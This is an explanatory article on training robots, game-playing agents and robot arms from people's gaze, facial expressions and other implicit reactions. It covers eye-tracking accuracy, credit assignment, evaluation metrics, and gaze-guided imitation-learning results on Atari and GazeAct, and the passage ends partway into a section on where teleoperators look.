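# Gaze, facial expressions and other nonverbal reactions as feedback for learning machines

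## What nonverbal feedback is and how a machine can learn from it

Nonverbal feedback is the information about a machine's behaviour that people give through their gaze, facial expressions, posture and tone of voice. Engineers have tried to train robots, game-playing programs and chatbots on it, either alongside or instead of the ratings and corrections that people give deliberately. People react anyway, so providing this information takes no extra effort. However, they react for their own reasons, and the machine has to infer what a frown means.

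A woman is reading on her sofa when her robot vacuum gets stuck on the fringe of a rug. She looks up at the fringe, frowns, and then gives the run one star out of five in the vacuum's app. The star rating is explicit feedback because she gives it in order to instruct the machine. A button press, a correction or a comparison would also count. The look and the frown are implicit feedback, which she gives without meaning to teach the machine anything. Her look is an attention signal, which shows where the trouble is, and her frown is an evaluative signal, which suggests that she minds. Neither signal alone provides both pieces of information.

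The distinction between explicit and implicit feedback comes from research on search engines, according to *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018). People who search act to finish their own task, and they may not know that the system treats their behaviour as a judgement. Later papers define "implicit" in different ways. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates the form of feedback from the intention behind it, so a deliberate gesture or spoken comment counts as implicit, while a grimace at a household robot that cleans badly is both implicit and unintended. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses "implicit" only for reactions that aren't meant to communicate, such as scowling at a robot vacuum. This narrower sense is more useful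 for asking what a machine can learn from people who aren't trying to teach it.

### Agents, rewards and demonstrations

An agent is anything that chooses actions in an environment, such as a robot vacuum in a flat, a program in a video game, or a chatbot composing an answer. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose those actions, and is usually a neural network.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent observes the state of its environment, acts, then observes the new state and receives one number, the reward. Training pushes the policy towards actions that maximise total reward over time. This total is usually r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the vacuum receives +1 for each clean patch and −5 for getting stuck, and γ is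 0.9, getting stuck three steps from now lowers the total by 5 × 0.9³, or about 3.6, which is enough to favour steering away from the fringe before reaching it.

Somebody has to supply those numbers, but Metz and colleagues point out that for many real tasks, writing a valid reward function is as hard as solving the task. The usual alternative is to learn an estimate of the reward from people's judgements. For chatbots, these judgements are mostly choices between two answers.

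Imitation learning needs no reward. The agent learns its policy by copying one or more proficient agents, which *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) collectively calls the expert. For example, a person might steer a robot vacuum around a rug by remote control a few dozen times, and the policy learns to steer the same way in the same situations. The recordings don't show why the person steered that way, so if a lamp always stood beside the rug, the policy may learn to avoid lamps.

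### Where a reaction can enter training

The lamp problem is where gaze can help. If the person with the remote control looked at the fringe and never at the lamp, the gaze recording is a hint about which input matters. Engineers can hand the network a map of the gaze as an extra input, or they can add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

error in the copied actions + λ × mismatch between where the network's attention falls and where the person looked

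When λ is zero, this is ordinary imitation learning. A larger λ makes the network follow human gaze more closely, including glances unrelated to the task.

A reaction can also stand in for the reward itself. Metz and colleagues describe this as translating a raw measurement into a target (the piece of behaviour that the feedback concerns) and a value for that target. The translation is trivial for a star rating, but a frown requires a trained model, called a reaction mapping. This model needs its own training data, such as recordings of people watching events whose value the researchers already knew. The approach is ambitious because any systematic error in the mapping becomes an error in the agent's goal.

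The simplest use of nonverbal feedback is as an alarm. A robot vacuum that spreads spilled yoghurt across the kitchen may pass all its internal checks while its owner's face immediately shows that something is wrong. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (human-robot interaction) by Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023) identifies such errors, which people notice and the robot misses, as where social cues could help. An alarm only has to distinguish trouble from no trouble. The robot can then stop, ask, or mark the moment for later training, but the alarm alone doesn't show what the robot should have done instead.

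### How cameras and microphones turn reactions into numbers

An eye tracker records many gaze coordinates per second. Software groups them into fixations, the short periods in which the eyes rest on one spot, each with a position and a duration. *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) reports that museum visitors aged 19 to 34 spent about 324 milliseconds per fixation, and those aged 75 and older about 397. A system that treats long fixations as a sign of interest would therefore rate older people as more interested in whatever they look at.

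The precision of eye tracking depends heavily on the equipment. Laboratory trackers use infrared light and take 500 to 2,000 samples a second, whereas webcams work without it and take 30 to 60 (Belopolsky and Perdreau, 2026, *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*). Belopolsky and Perdreau tested their own company's webcam tracker on 505 people at home. Just after calibration, its estimates missed the target by 2.39 centimetres on average. On a stricter thirteen-point check the error was 3.18 centimetres, and it rose to 3.77 after three minutes of a game that encouraged head movement. Errors were larger for people wearing glasses. In a matched comparison, WebGazer, the most widely used webcam tracker, missed by 4.51 centimetres, against 2.18 for the company's product. Errors of this size cover several lines of text, so a webcam can show which paragraph someone is reading but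 hardly which word. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026) likewise finds webcam measurements valid mainly for larger areas and sustained fixations.

Most researchers who analyze faces start from the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks expressions down into action units, each a movement of facial muscles. Action unit 1 raises the inner eyebrow and action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Software marks each unit as present or absent, or rates its intensity from 0 to 5. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit in which one network finds the face in each video frame, another locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, and a third extracts general features of the face. From these the system computes action units, an emotion label and the angles of both eyes. Other tools, including the older OpenFace 2.0, add head pose, which is the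 position and rotation of the head. Because cameras sit in different places, Cui and colleagues subtract a running average from the pose. They then look for the rhythmic changes that a nod or a shake of the head produces.

These outputs are guesses. Hu and colleagues report F1 scores of about 60 on two standard video collections, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed movements and false detections. Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAHBU*, ran the released software on their own selection from the same two collections and got 73 on one and 28 on the other. On a third collection, they got 6.5. They were presenting a rival toolkit, but its scores also varied, from 30 to 77. So a reaction mapping that works in one room with one camera may receive much less accurate input in another.

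Software cuts a microphone recording into short slices, measures the pitch and loudness of each, and derives rhythm and pauses from the sequence. Together these make up prosody, which is everything in speech apart from the words.

### What a frown could mean

Even if all the measurements are right and the woman on the sofa did frown, a machine still has to work out what she was reacting to, whether the reaction was favourable, and whether her expression reflected her opinion.

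Timing alone leaves the cause of a reaction uncertain. Suppose the vacuum turns at 1 second, speeds up at 2 seconds and bumps a chair at 3 seconds, and she frowns at 3.4 seconds. The bump came only 0.4 seconds before the frown, which may be too soon for her to have reacted to it. In the recordings of Cui and colleagues, events clustered about 1.47 seconds before a frown began, which would suggest that she frowned because the vacuum sped up. But reactions of all kinds in the recordings began anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it, a range that covers all three actions. She could even have been reacting to a collision at 5 seconds that she saw coming.

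The standard response is to spread the blame. TAMER, a method for training agents with human feedback such as button clicks, assumes a distribution of human delays and gives each recent action a share of the feedback equal to the probability that the feedback was meant for it, as *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. If the frown counts as −1, the shares depend on the assumed delays:

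| Action | Time before the frown | Share if all delays up to 2 s are equally likely | Share if delays follow a bell curve around 1.47 s (standard deviation 0.8 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn, at 1 s | 2.4 s | 0 | −0.27 |
| Speed up, at 2 s | 1.4 s | −0.50 | −0.52 |
| Bump, at 3 s | 0.4 s | −0.50 | −0.21 |

Both columns assign some blame to two actions that didn't cause the frown, or to one at best. Over many frowns these errors can average out, as long as the vacuum doesn't always perform the same actions in the same order. Researchers often choose the flat distribution, though *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) calls the best choice unclear and largely unexplored. Ignoring the delay is worse than guessing it. In the experiments of *DQN-TAMER* (2018), treating feedback as immediate could harm learning, while an algorithm that modelled the delay succeeded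 even when it assumed the wrong distribution.

Something other than the machine may also cause a reaction. People's faces move when the light changes or when they sneeze or yawn, so Bremers and colleagues advise treating a cue as something that correlates with failure, without reading a meaning into it.

It can be hard to tell whether a smile is favourable, because smiles can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Cui and colleagues found that smiles made up a large portion of their observers' gestures but did not correlate with good or bad events, although several earlier systems had counted every smile as approval. Frowns and nods were more informative. Gaze hints avoid this difficulty because they are not interpreted as approval or disapproval.

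People's faces don't always show their opinions. People smile, nod and shake their heads less at a failing robot when nobody else is present, so a blank face is weak evidence of contentment when someone is alone with the robot. Someone who knows that the machine adapts to reactions can also fake them. Emotions don't have fixed expressions, either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs in which only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent facial expressions.

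### How to read the scores

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, means little without the base rate, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If 10 of 100 video clips of people watching the vacuum contain an error, a detector that never raises the alarm is right 90 times. A second detector that raises it 12 times, 6 of them for real errors, is also right 90 times, because it correctly classifies 6 clips with an error and 84 without one.

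F1 tells them apart by combining precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that were right (6 of 12, or 0.5), and recall is the share of errors that the detector caught (6 of 10, or 0.6). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, here "error" and "no error", so the rare class counts as much as the common one.

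| | Detector that never raises the alarm | Detector that raises it 12 times |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| F1 for errors | 0 | 0.55 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

Many models score how strongly a clip suggests an error, and someone must then choose the score that triggers an alarm. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures performance without that choice. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen error clip above a randomly chosen uneventful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If an error clip scores 0.7 and four uneventful clips score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the model ranks three of the four pairs correctly, and the AUC is 0.75. Chance can be too low a baseline, however. Sirotkina tested six programs that predict where people look in news images, and a map that marked only the centre of the image beat them all, with 0.715 against 0.692 for the best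 program. Once she corrected for people's tendency to look at the centre, the map fell to 0.502 and the best program scored 0.543.

Kendall's rank correlation (τ) measures how closely two orderings agree. It is the number of pairs that both orderings arrange the same way, minus the number they arrange oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if the owner ranks docking first, bumping a chair second and falling downstairs third, and a model swaps the last two, then two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. Identical orderings give 1, reversed orderings give −1, and random guessing averages 0.

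Any of these numbers can also look better or worse depending on whose data the researchers held back for testing. With recordings of 20 people, they might train a model on the first half of every recording and test it on the second half. In this within-person test, the model can benefit from having seen each person's resting face and habitual smile. Or they might train on 19 people and test on the twentieth. This cross-person test better matches a new vacuum. A product that spends a week learning its owner's habits is closer to the within-person case.

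## Atari players' eye movements as a guide for game-playing agents

Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s are a standard test for learning agents because they demand quick visual decisions and are easy to control in an experiment. *AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) recorded three people's eye movements as they played eight of these games, and trained an imitator on both their actions and their gaze. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) provided a larger dataset, which several later experiments reused. It contains 117 hours of play by four amateurs in 20 games, with almost 8 million actions and 329 million gaze samples. The players moved their eyes only to play, so the recordings show what they attended to but contain no evaluative feedback.

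People take about 250 to 300 milliseconds to react to what they see, so a recording made at the games' normal speed of 60 frames a second would pair many actions with the wrong frame. In one Breakout example, the player sees the ball heading left but moves the paddle 17 frames later, when the ball is already lost. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues made the game pause on every frame until the player pressed a key. Anyone who held the key down played at 20 frames a second. The pauses also gave players time to look at everything they needed. On one crowded frame of Frostbite, the player took 1,158 milliseconds and made several eye movements. The eye tracker's average error was 0.56 centimetres, about a quarter of the error that Belopolsky and Perdreau measured for their webcam tracker.

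### When an imitator copies the wrong cue

Causal confusion occurs when an imitator bases its actions on something that merely accompanies the right action, as when the robot vacuum learned to avoid lamps instead of rugs. In the standard example, a car's dashboard has a light that is on whenever the driver brakes, so an imitator trained on recordings of the driver may learn to brake only when the light is on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) proposed an Atari version of this problem, in which every training image also shows the player's previous action.

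Suppose a player in Hero, a maze game, walks left for 20 frames and then right for 20, and each frame has the player's previous action printed on it. The printed action matches the current one in 38 of the 39 frames after the first, so an imitator can be right 97% of the time by repeating it, without learning anything about the maze. When the imitator plays alone, the printed action is its own last move, so once it walks left, it keeps walking left into a wall.

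In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Short and colleagues (2020) compared imitators trained on clean game images with imitators trained on images that had the action printed on them, using 15 minutes of play per game. In Hero, a plain imitator scored 13,255 points with clean images and 110 with the printed action. An imitator trained with a loss term based on players' gaze scored 19,023 and 10,038. Across 20 games, the printed action lowered scores by an average of 48% for the plain imitators and 34% for the gaze-trained ones.

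So gaze reduced the confusion without removing it, even though the test was favourable. Saran and colleagues added the text to existing recordings, so the players couldn't have looked at it, whereas a driver might well look at a real brake light.

Gaze can also help when there is no misleading cue. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among enemies that look identical. If one is to the left and another is above, the player's gaze shows which one the player is going for, which can't be determined from the picture alone.

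### Masking the image with predicted gaze

AGIL, short for attention-guided imitation learning, trains two networks. The gaze network receives the last four frames and outputs a heat map of where a player would probably look. AGIL then multiplies each pixel of the current frame by the heat map's value at that spot, so areas far from the expected gaze fade to black. The policy network processes the masked image and the original in separate channels, averages the results and outputs a probability for each of the 18 possible actions. It uses the original as well because players also rely on memory and peripheral vision. After training, the gaze network supplies the heat maps, so the agent can play without an eye tracker.

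In the 2018 experiment, AGIL outscored a plain imitation-learning agent in all eight games after both were trained on the same 1,335 minutes of play. The margins ranged from 3% in Freeway to 1,144% in Breakout. On the 20 games of Atari-HEAD, scores rose in 19, and the average gain was 115%. The Enduro score fell from 418 points to 395, while the scores in Freeway, Hero and Space Invaders rose by less than half a percent.

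That average is much higher because of Breakout, where the score rose from 1.3 points to 16.1, or by 1,138%. Human players averaged 440 points. Scores in the other nineteen games rose by just over 61% on average, and the median gain was 52%.

Some of this gain came from AGIL's second channel making the network larger, rather than from gaze. To separate the two effects, Saran and colleagues built a control that fed the unmasked image into both channels. With 300 minutes of play per game, the average improvement over plain imitation was 28% for the control and 52% for AGIL. With 15 minutes, the figures were 1% and 10%.

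Gaze also differs between players. When Zhang and colleagues trained the gaze network on one person and tested it on the same person, its predicted heat maps had a correlation of 0.478 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.387 when they tested it on a different person.

### Letting the network ignore gaze

Where a player looks doesn't always matter for the next move. Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani (2020), in *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games*, therefore put a gate between the gaze network and the policy network. The gate outputs 1 or 0 for each frame, and the software multiplies the predicted gaze map by that number before passing it to the policy network as an extra input. When the gate outputs 0, the policy network receives only the game image. In Breakout, the gate opened while the ball was falling towards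 the paddle and closed while it was rising, when no move can affect the score. In each of the six games tested, the gate used gaze in at most 37% of frames, and in Seaquest in only 7%.

The gated network scored higher than a plain imitator in all six games, though in Phoenix the difference was not statistically significant. But the plain imitator was a weak baseline. It scored 528 in Centipede and 265 in Ms. Pac-Man, while Zhang and colleagues' plain imitator had scored 6,169 and 1,168 using the same dataset.

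A better comparison is with a gate that opened at random, because the rest of the network was the same. The trained gate scored higher in every game, for example 608 to 408 in Asterix. Its advantage over AGIL is less certain. The two scored about the same in Breakout, and Thammineni and colleagues report a significant lead for the trained gate in Centipede, 13,023 to 12,099 (p < 0.01). But applying the same test to their published means and standard deviations, for 30 games each, gives a p-value of about 0.4.

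### Comparing the network's attention with the player's

Both of these designs need predicted gaze during play. Saran and colleagues use gaze only in training, through what they call a coverage-based gaze loss (CGL). The last image-processing layer of the policy network produces a grid of activations, with high values where the network responds strongly to that part of the picture. A softmax function converts these activations *f* into shares *f′* that add up to 1:

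f′ᵢⱼ = exp(fᵢⱼ) ÷ (sum of exp(f) over all cells)

The loss compares these shares with the gaze map *g*, which also adds up to 1:

CGL(g, f′) = Σᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ × log[(gᵢⱼ + ε) ÷ (f′ᵢⱼ + ε)]

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training minimises (1 − α) × the error in the copied actions + α × CGL. The researchers tried seven values of α from 0.01 to 0.9.

Where the player didn't look, g is 0 and the whole term disappears. Saran and colleagues conclude that the loss doesn't penalise the network for attending to regions the player ignored, which they wanted because players may use such regions without looking at them. But the softmax undermines this. Take a Breakout screen divided into four cells, with the player's gaze split equally between the ball and the bricks:

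| Activations (ball, bricks, paddle, empty corner) | Shares after softmax | CGL |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.37, 0.37, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 1, 1, 2, 1 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.48, 0.17 | 1.05 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17, 0.48 | 1.05 |

In the third row, the network responds to the ball and bricks exactly as strongly as in the first, but the loss is higher because the extra activation at the paddle reduces their shares of the total. Attention to regions the player ignored therefore increases the loss, but it doesn't matter which of those regions receives it.

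With 15 minutes of play per game, the imitator scored higher with the loss than without it in 19 of 20 games. The exception was Enduro, where the score fell from 11.7 to 4.2. The average gain was 95%, or 42% excluding Montezuma's Revenge, where the score rose from 100 to 1,200. With 300 minutes of play per game, the loss raised scores in all 20 games, by 86% on average.

Saran and colleagues also tested whether they needed an eye tracker. They replaced the gaze map with a map of what had moved between frames, in a variant of imitation learning where the agent sees the recorded screens but not the player's actions. With 300 minutes of play, the gaze map improved scores by 344% on average and the motion map by 213%. Nearly all of that difference comes from Centipede. Across the other 16 games that both averages include, the average improvement is about 108% with either map.

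In a related design, Bera, Goecks and colleagues (2021), in *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations*, trained one network to predict both the pilot's joystick movements and where on the screen the pilot was looking. Training minimised the sum of the two errors, so the layers shared by both outputs had to retain information about what the pilot was looking at. The task was to fly a simulated drone through a forest to find a truck. It ran in real time because a method that depends on pausing the world won't work for a real drone. After 180 training flights, the network reached the truck in 30.5% of test flights, compared with 16.8% without gaze. With or without gaze, the drone collided with something about half the time.

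### Higher scores or fewer demonstrations?

In most of their comparisons, Saran and colleagues show that their method scores higher with the same number of demonstrations. This is slightly different from being more efficient with limited data, which is how they describe it. Testing whether gaze can replace demonstrations requires comparing a little play with gaze against a lot of play without it.

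An imitator trained on 15 minutes of play with gaze data beat one trained on 300 minutes without it in 13 of 20 games. In eight of those 13, however, the imitator without gaze also did better with 15 minutes than with 300, so these wins don't show that gaze made up for a twentyfold cut in demonstrations. The short recordings came from a single session, while the long ones mixed four players, whose different habits may have made them harder to copy. In the other 12 games more play did help, and 15 minutes with gaze still won in five, including Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. In Road Runner it scored 12,723 points, against 29,433 for 300 minutes without gaze. Gaze can sometimes replace a large number of demonstrations, but it didn't in most of the games where more demonstrations helped.

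### Retests in 2025 and 2026

For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded a new dataset of 1,160 minutes in 15 games and used it to compare their method with the earlier ones. Like the coverage loss, GABRIL uses gaze only in training. It penalises the squared difference between the network's attention and a gaze map at every point, including regions the player ignored. The gaze map also includes fainter traces of where the player looked shortly before and after, because people remember what they have just seen and often look at things that are about to matter.

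The gains of the earlier methods almost vanished. The table gives average improvements over a plain imitator:

| Method | Earlier tests on Atari-HEAD | GABRIL's test, normal games | GABRIL's test, previous action printed on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIL | 115% (Zhang and colleagues); 10% to 52% (Saran and colleagues) | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Coverage-based gaze loss | 86% to 95% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Predicting gaze and action together | none | 5.2% | 12.8% |
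| GABRIL | none | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| Hiding random objects, no gaze | none | 13.0% | 11.3% |

Part of the drop occurs because the plain imitator scored 6.8 in Breakout here and only 1.3 in the Atari-HEAD experiment, so the same number of extra points is a much smaller percentage. Banayeeanzade and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, although they tuned the settings of all the methods they compared. They collected new data because plain imitators did badly on Atari-HEAD, and they suspect that its players were not good enough. Their suspicion is hard to reconcile with the players' scores, which matched or beat world records in eight games.

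The last row is the least favorable to gaze. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced a method that randomly hides whole objects during training so the network can't rely on any single one. The method needs no eye tracker and did as well as GABRIL in normal games. Gaze had a clear advantage only when the misleading cue was present. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, with gains of 21.9% and 29.3%.

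GABRIL did not improve scores in the normal versions of Assault, Enduro and Road Runner. With the printed action, it beat the plain imitator in 14 of 15 games, but in 11 it still scored less than a plain imitator that had never seen the printed action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues add that their method doesn't address confusion over time. An agent that sees several past frames can work out the previous action from the movement on screen and repeat it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this problem separately. Gaze can't rule out this shortcut, because the clue lies in the objects the player is watching.

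In Seaquest and Demon Attack, GABRIL still performed reasonably well when only 20% of the gaze data was available. This reduces the amount of eye tracking needed, though not the number of demonstrations. The method also improved a simulated car's driving score by about 8%, and *GazeAct* (2026) applies a similar loss term to robot arms.

*Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) applies gaze to statements about objects instead of pixels. The system converts each Atari-HEAD frame into statements such as "the player is close to the enemy", each with a probability, and multiplies that probability by a gaze score. If 50% of the predicted gaze falls on the player's character and 40% on the enemy, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, which lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.63. Logical rules then choose the action, so a person can read the reasons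 for it. The risk is that if the player saw something without looking directly at it, the probability of a statement about it falls close to zero.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

All of these agents copied recorded behaviour. There is less evidence that gaze helps agents that learn by trial and error. Saran and colleagues tested their loss in T-REX, a method that learns a reward from demonstrations ranked by score and then trains an agent to maximise it. Gaze shaped only the learned reward. With 30 minutes of play, scores rose in 15 of 20 games. The most impressive gain was in Asterix, from 5,023 to 66,445. Ms. Pac-Man fell from 967 to 577, and four games stayed at zero. The reported average gain of 390% includes Frostbite, where an increase from 1 point to 37 counts as 3,567%. A plain imitator with half as much data scored 1,628 in that game.

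In *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) trained agents to play six games using the game scores as reward. Some agents received only the 16% of image features that a network trained on Atari-HEAD predicted people would look at, and they performed poorly in every game. Other agents received the same proportion of features, chosen by a second network that had learned which parts of the screen best predicted the players' actions. On average, these agents did slightly better than agents that received all the features, but the difference is uncertain because there were only three training runs per game.

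Since both masks hid the same amount, the gaze mask must have hidden more of what the agent needed. Krauss and Yairi point out that eye tracking misses whatever players notice at the edge of their vision or keep in memory. In the racing game Enduro, people mostly watch the distant road and hardly look at their own car, but an agent needs to see the car to steer it. AGIL avoids this problem by keeping the full image alongside the masked one. Krauss and Yairi did not try that with reinforcement learning, and they note that gentler uses of gaze might perform differently.

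## Teleoperators' gaze in training robot arms: the GazeAct dataset

Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Engineers usually adapt such a model to a new job with recordings of a person steering the arm by remote control (teleoperation). Each recording pairs every camera frame with a movement, but it includes the instruction, such as "open the rice cooker", only once and does not mark the small button the operator was looking at. *GazeAct*, a dataset and training method from October 2026, uses eye tracking to add where the operator was looking.

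### Recording gaze on the robot's own cameras

Twenty people each performed 40 tasks 15 times, producing 12,000 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each, or roughly 100 hours in total. The tasks came from homes, hospitals, kitchens, laboratories and sports, and included putting a red pill in a pill case and hammering a nail. Operators controlled a two-armed robot while watching a screen with an eye tracker that sampled their gaze 300 times a second. The screen showed one camera's view at a time, and operators could switch between a fixed camera above the table and a camera on each of the robot's wrists.

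Because the operators watched the robot's own camera feed, each gaze point already had a position in an image that the policy would later receive. But the policy receives all three images at once, so software has to transfer each gaze point to the two views the operator wasn't watching. It uses depth measurements to locate the point in the room, projects it into the other cameras' images, and then searches nearby for matching visual details. An annotator checked 300 frames and found an average error of 1.36 patches, the small squares into which the model divides an image. Without the search for matching details, the error was 2.57 patches.

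The transfer fails when something blocks the view or when two cameras capture different parts of the scene. Across five tasks, it succeeded for 79.4% of left-wrist targets and 71.0% of right-wrist targets. When it fails, the software uses a target in the centre of the image.

### From a gaze point to a training loss

The software places a blurred spot, shaped like a bell curve, on the gaze point. It combines the spots from a short time window, so that tiny eye movements have less influence, and the result is a heatmap. Then it adds up the heat within each patch and divides by the total:

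Gⱼ = heat in patch j ÷ heat in the whole image

These shares add up to 1. The model produces a comparable set of shares, S, which describes its attention. In the last layer that combines language and vision, it compares a summary of the instruction with each patch, and a softmax turns the results into shares. Training minimises

L = L_action + λ × KL(G ‖ S), where KL(G ‖ S) = Σⱼ Gⱼ × log(Gⱼ ÷ Sⱼ)

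L_action is the error in the copied movements. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Saran and colleagues' coverage-based loss without the ε, so it grows as the model neglects patches the operator looked at.

Take an image with only four patches, which show the rice cooker's button, its lid, some bare table in the centre and an empty corner. If they contain 12, 6, 2 and 0 units of heat, G is 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. For a model that attends equally to all four, the divergence is

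0.6 × log(0.6 ÷ 0.25) + 0.3 × log(0.3 ÷ 0.25) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.25) = 0.53 + 0.05 − 0.09 = 0.49

The corner drops out because the operator didn't look at it. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if the transfer had failed and the software had used a central target of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.

| Model's attention (button, lid, centre, corner) | Divergence from gaze target | Divergence from central target |
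|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.39 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.11 |

With a correct target, the loss favours the model in the second row, which attends mostly to the button, but with the central target it favours the model that attends to the bare table.

The weight λ scales the gaze term in the total loss. If the model attends to the table when the operator looked at the button, the term adds about 0.001 to the loss when λ is 0.001, and about 12 when λ is 10. The gaze term is used only in training, so the robot needs no eye tracker during operation.

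### Results on real and simulated robots

The researchers trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, on the same demonstrations with and without the gaze loss. They then tested each method on 18 tasks, with 100 trials per task. Half of the trials used the familiar set-up, and in the other half they moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractors.

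Average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. The smallest gain was 3 percentage points, for hitting a nail with a hammer, and the largest was 25, for placing a cup on a plate. A 3-point difference in 100 trials could easily be chance, but gains in all 18 tasks are unlikely to be. The gain was 11 points in familiar scenes and 10 in altered ones, so gaze didn't especially help with distractors. Hard tasks remained hard, and the robot moved a tennis ball between containers in only 28% of trials, up from 15%.

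A second model, OpenVLA, improved from 45.2% to 55.7% on six of the tasks. Success also rose from 57.9% to 69.6% on LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated benchmark where the robot has to pick up a bowl from one of ten locations, with gains at every location. The gaze data in this experiment came from people who only watched recordings of the task and didn't control the robot.

### Is human gaze the reason?

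A loss on attention might help simply by making the model concentrate on fewer patches. To test this, the researchers varied the target and the weight on six tasks:

| Target for the model's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Recorded gaze, λ = 0.001 | 73.5% |
| Recorded gaze, λ = 0.01 | 58.0% |
| Recorded gaze, λ = 10 | 38.0% |
| Output of a saliency model | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
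| All patches equally | 49.5% |

The content of the target clearly matters, since central and uniform targets did worse than no target. The saliency model, GLC, which estimates what attracts attention in an image, provided more than half of the benefit without an eye tracker. But GLC is a predictor of human gaze in first-person video, so the comparison is between recorded and predicted gaze, and we can learn little from it about targets that aren't based on human gaze.

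Making the weight ten times stronger removed the whole benefit, and the best value could be below 0.001, the lowest weight tested. These six tasks also benefited more from gaze than the other twelve, gaining 14 points on average compared with about 9.

Central targets did 4 points worse than no target, yet the software falls back on them when a transfer fails, which happens for 21% of left-wrist targets and 29% of right-wrist ones. This weakness probably does limited damage because the view that the operator was watching always keeps its recorded gaze. Leaving out the gaze term whenever a transfer fails would be simple, and other researchers can try this because the dataset includes the original recordings.

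### Predicted gaze and an independent test

Two of the researchers had already tried the same loss without recorded gaze. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, used GLC to add predicted gaze to existing robot data. They report averages over four simulated benchmarks at three points in training:

| Training steps | Without gaze | With predicted gaze |
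|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 58.1% | 62.6% |
| 20,000 | 68.8% | 74.5% |
| 30,000 | 82.0% | 90.8% |

They conclude that gaze makes learning faster. If success rose evenly between these measurements, the model with gaze reached 68.8% after about 15,000 steps and 82.0% after about 25,000, which saves around a fifth of the training. However, the gap was still growing when training stopped, so it's unclear whether the plain model would have caught up. On LIBERO-Spatial, about half of the improvement came from one of the ten locations, where success rose from 50% to 100%.

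Recorded gaze brought no advantage in this earlier work. When Pani and Yang refined GLC with the eye movements of people watching the simulation, the robot succeeded in 94.8% of trials, compared with 95.5% for the original predictor. In *GazeAct*, recorded gaze did 6 points better than predicted gaze, possibly because the "human" condition in the earlier experiment still used a predictor, which may have lost details of the recordings. Comparing percentages between the two papers is also risky, because the model without gaze reached 85.9% on LIBERO-Spatial in March and only 57.9% in October, after the same number of training steps but with a different base model.

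A separate group at Tsinghua University got less encouraging results with this loss. In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded gaze through a virtual-reality headset during 1,200 demonstrations of six two-armed tasks. Adding the loss raised average success from 26.3% to 33.3%, but success fell on the two longest tasks, from 16% to 8% for clearing a table and from 42% to 20% for folding a towel. The group was promoting a different method, kept the loss's weight from the earlier work, and trained each policy only once, so better tuning might have avoided these drops. Still, the steady gains in the Hong Kong experiments may not carry over to other robots.

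### When operators watch the gripper

People tend to look at a fork when they pick it up with their own hand, but they may have to keep checking the gripper when they steer a robot to do it. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Toyota and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology tested whether this difference matters.

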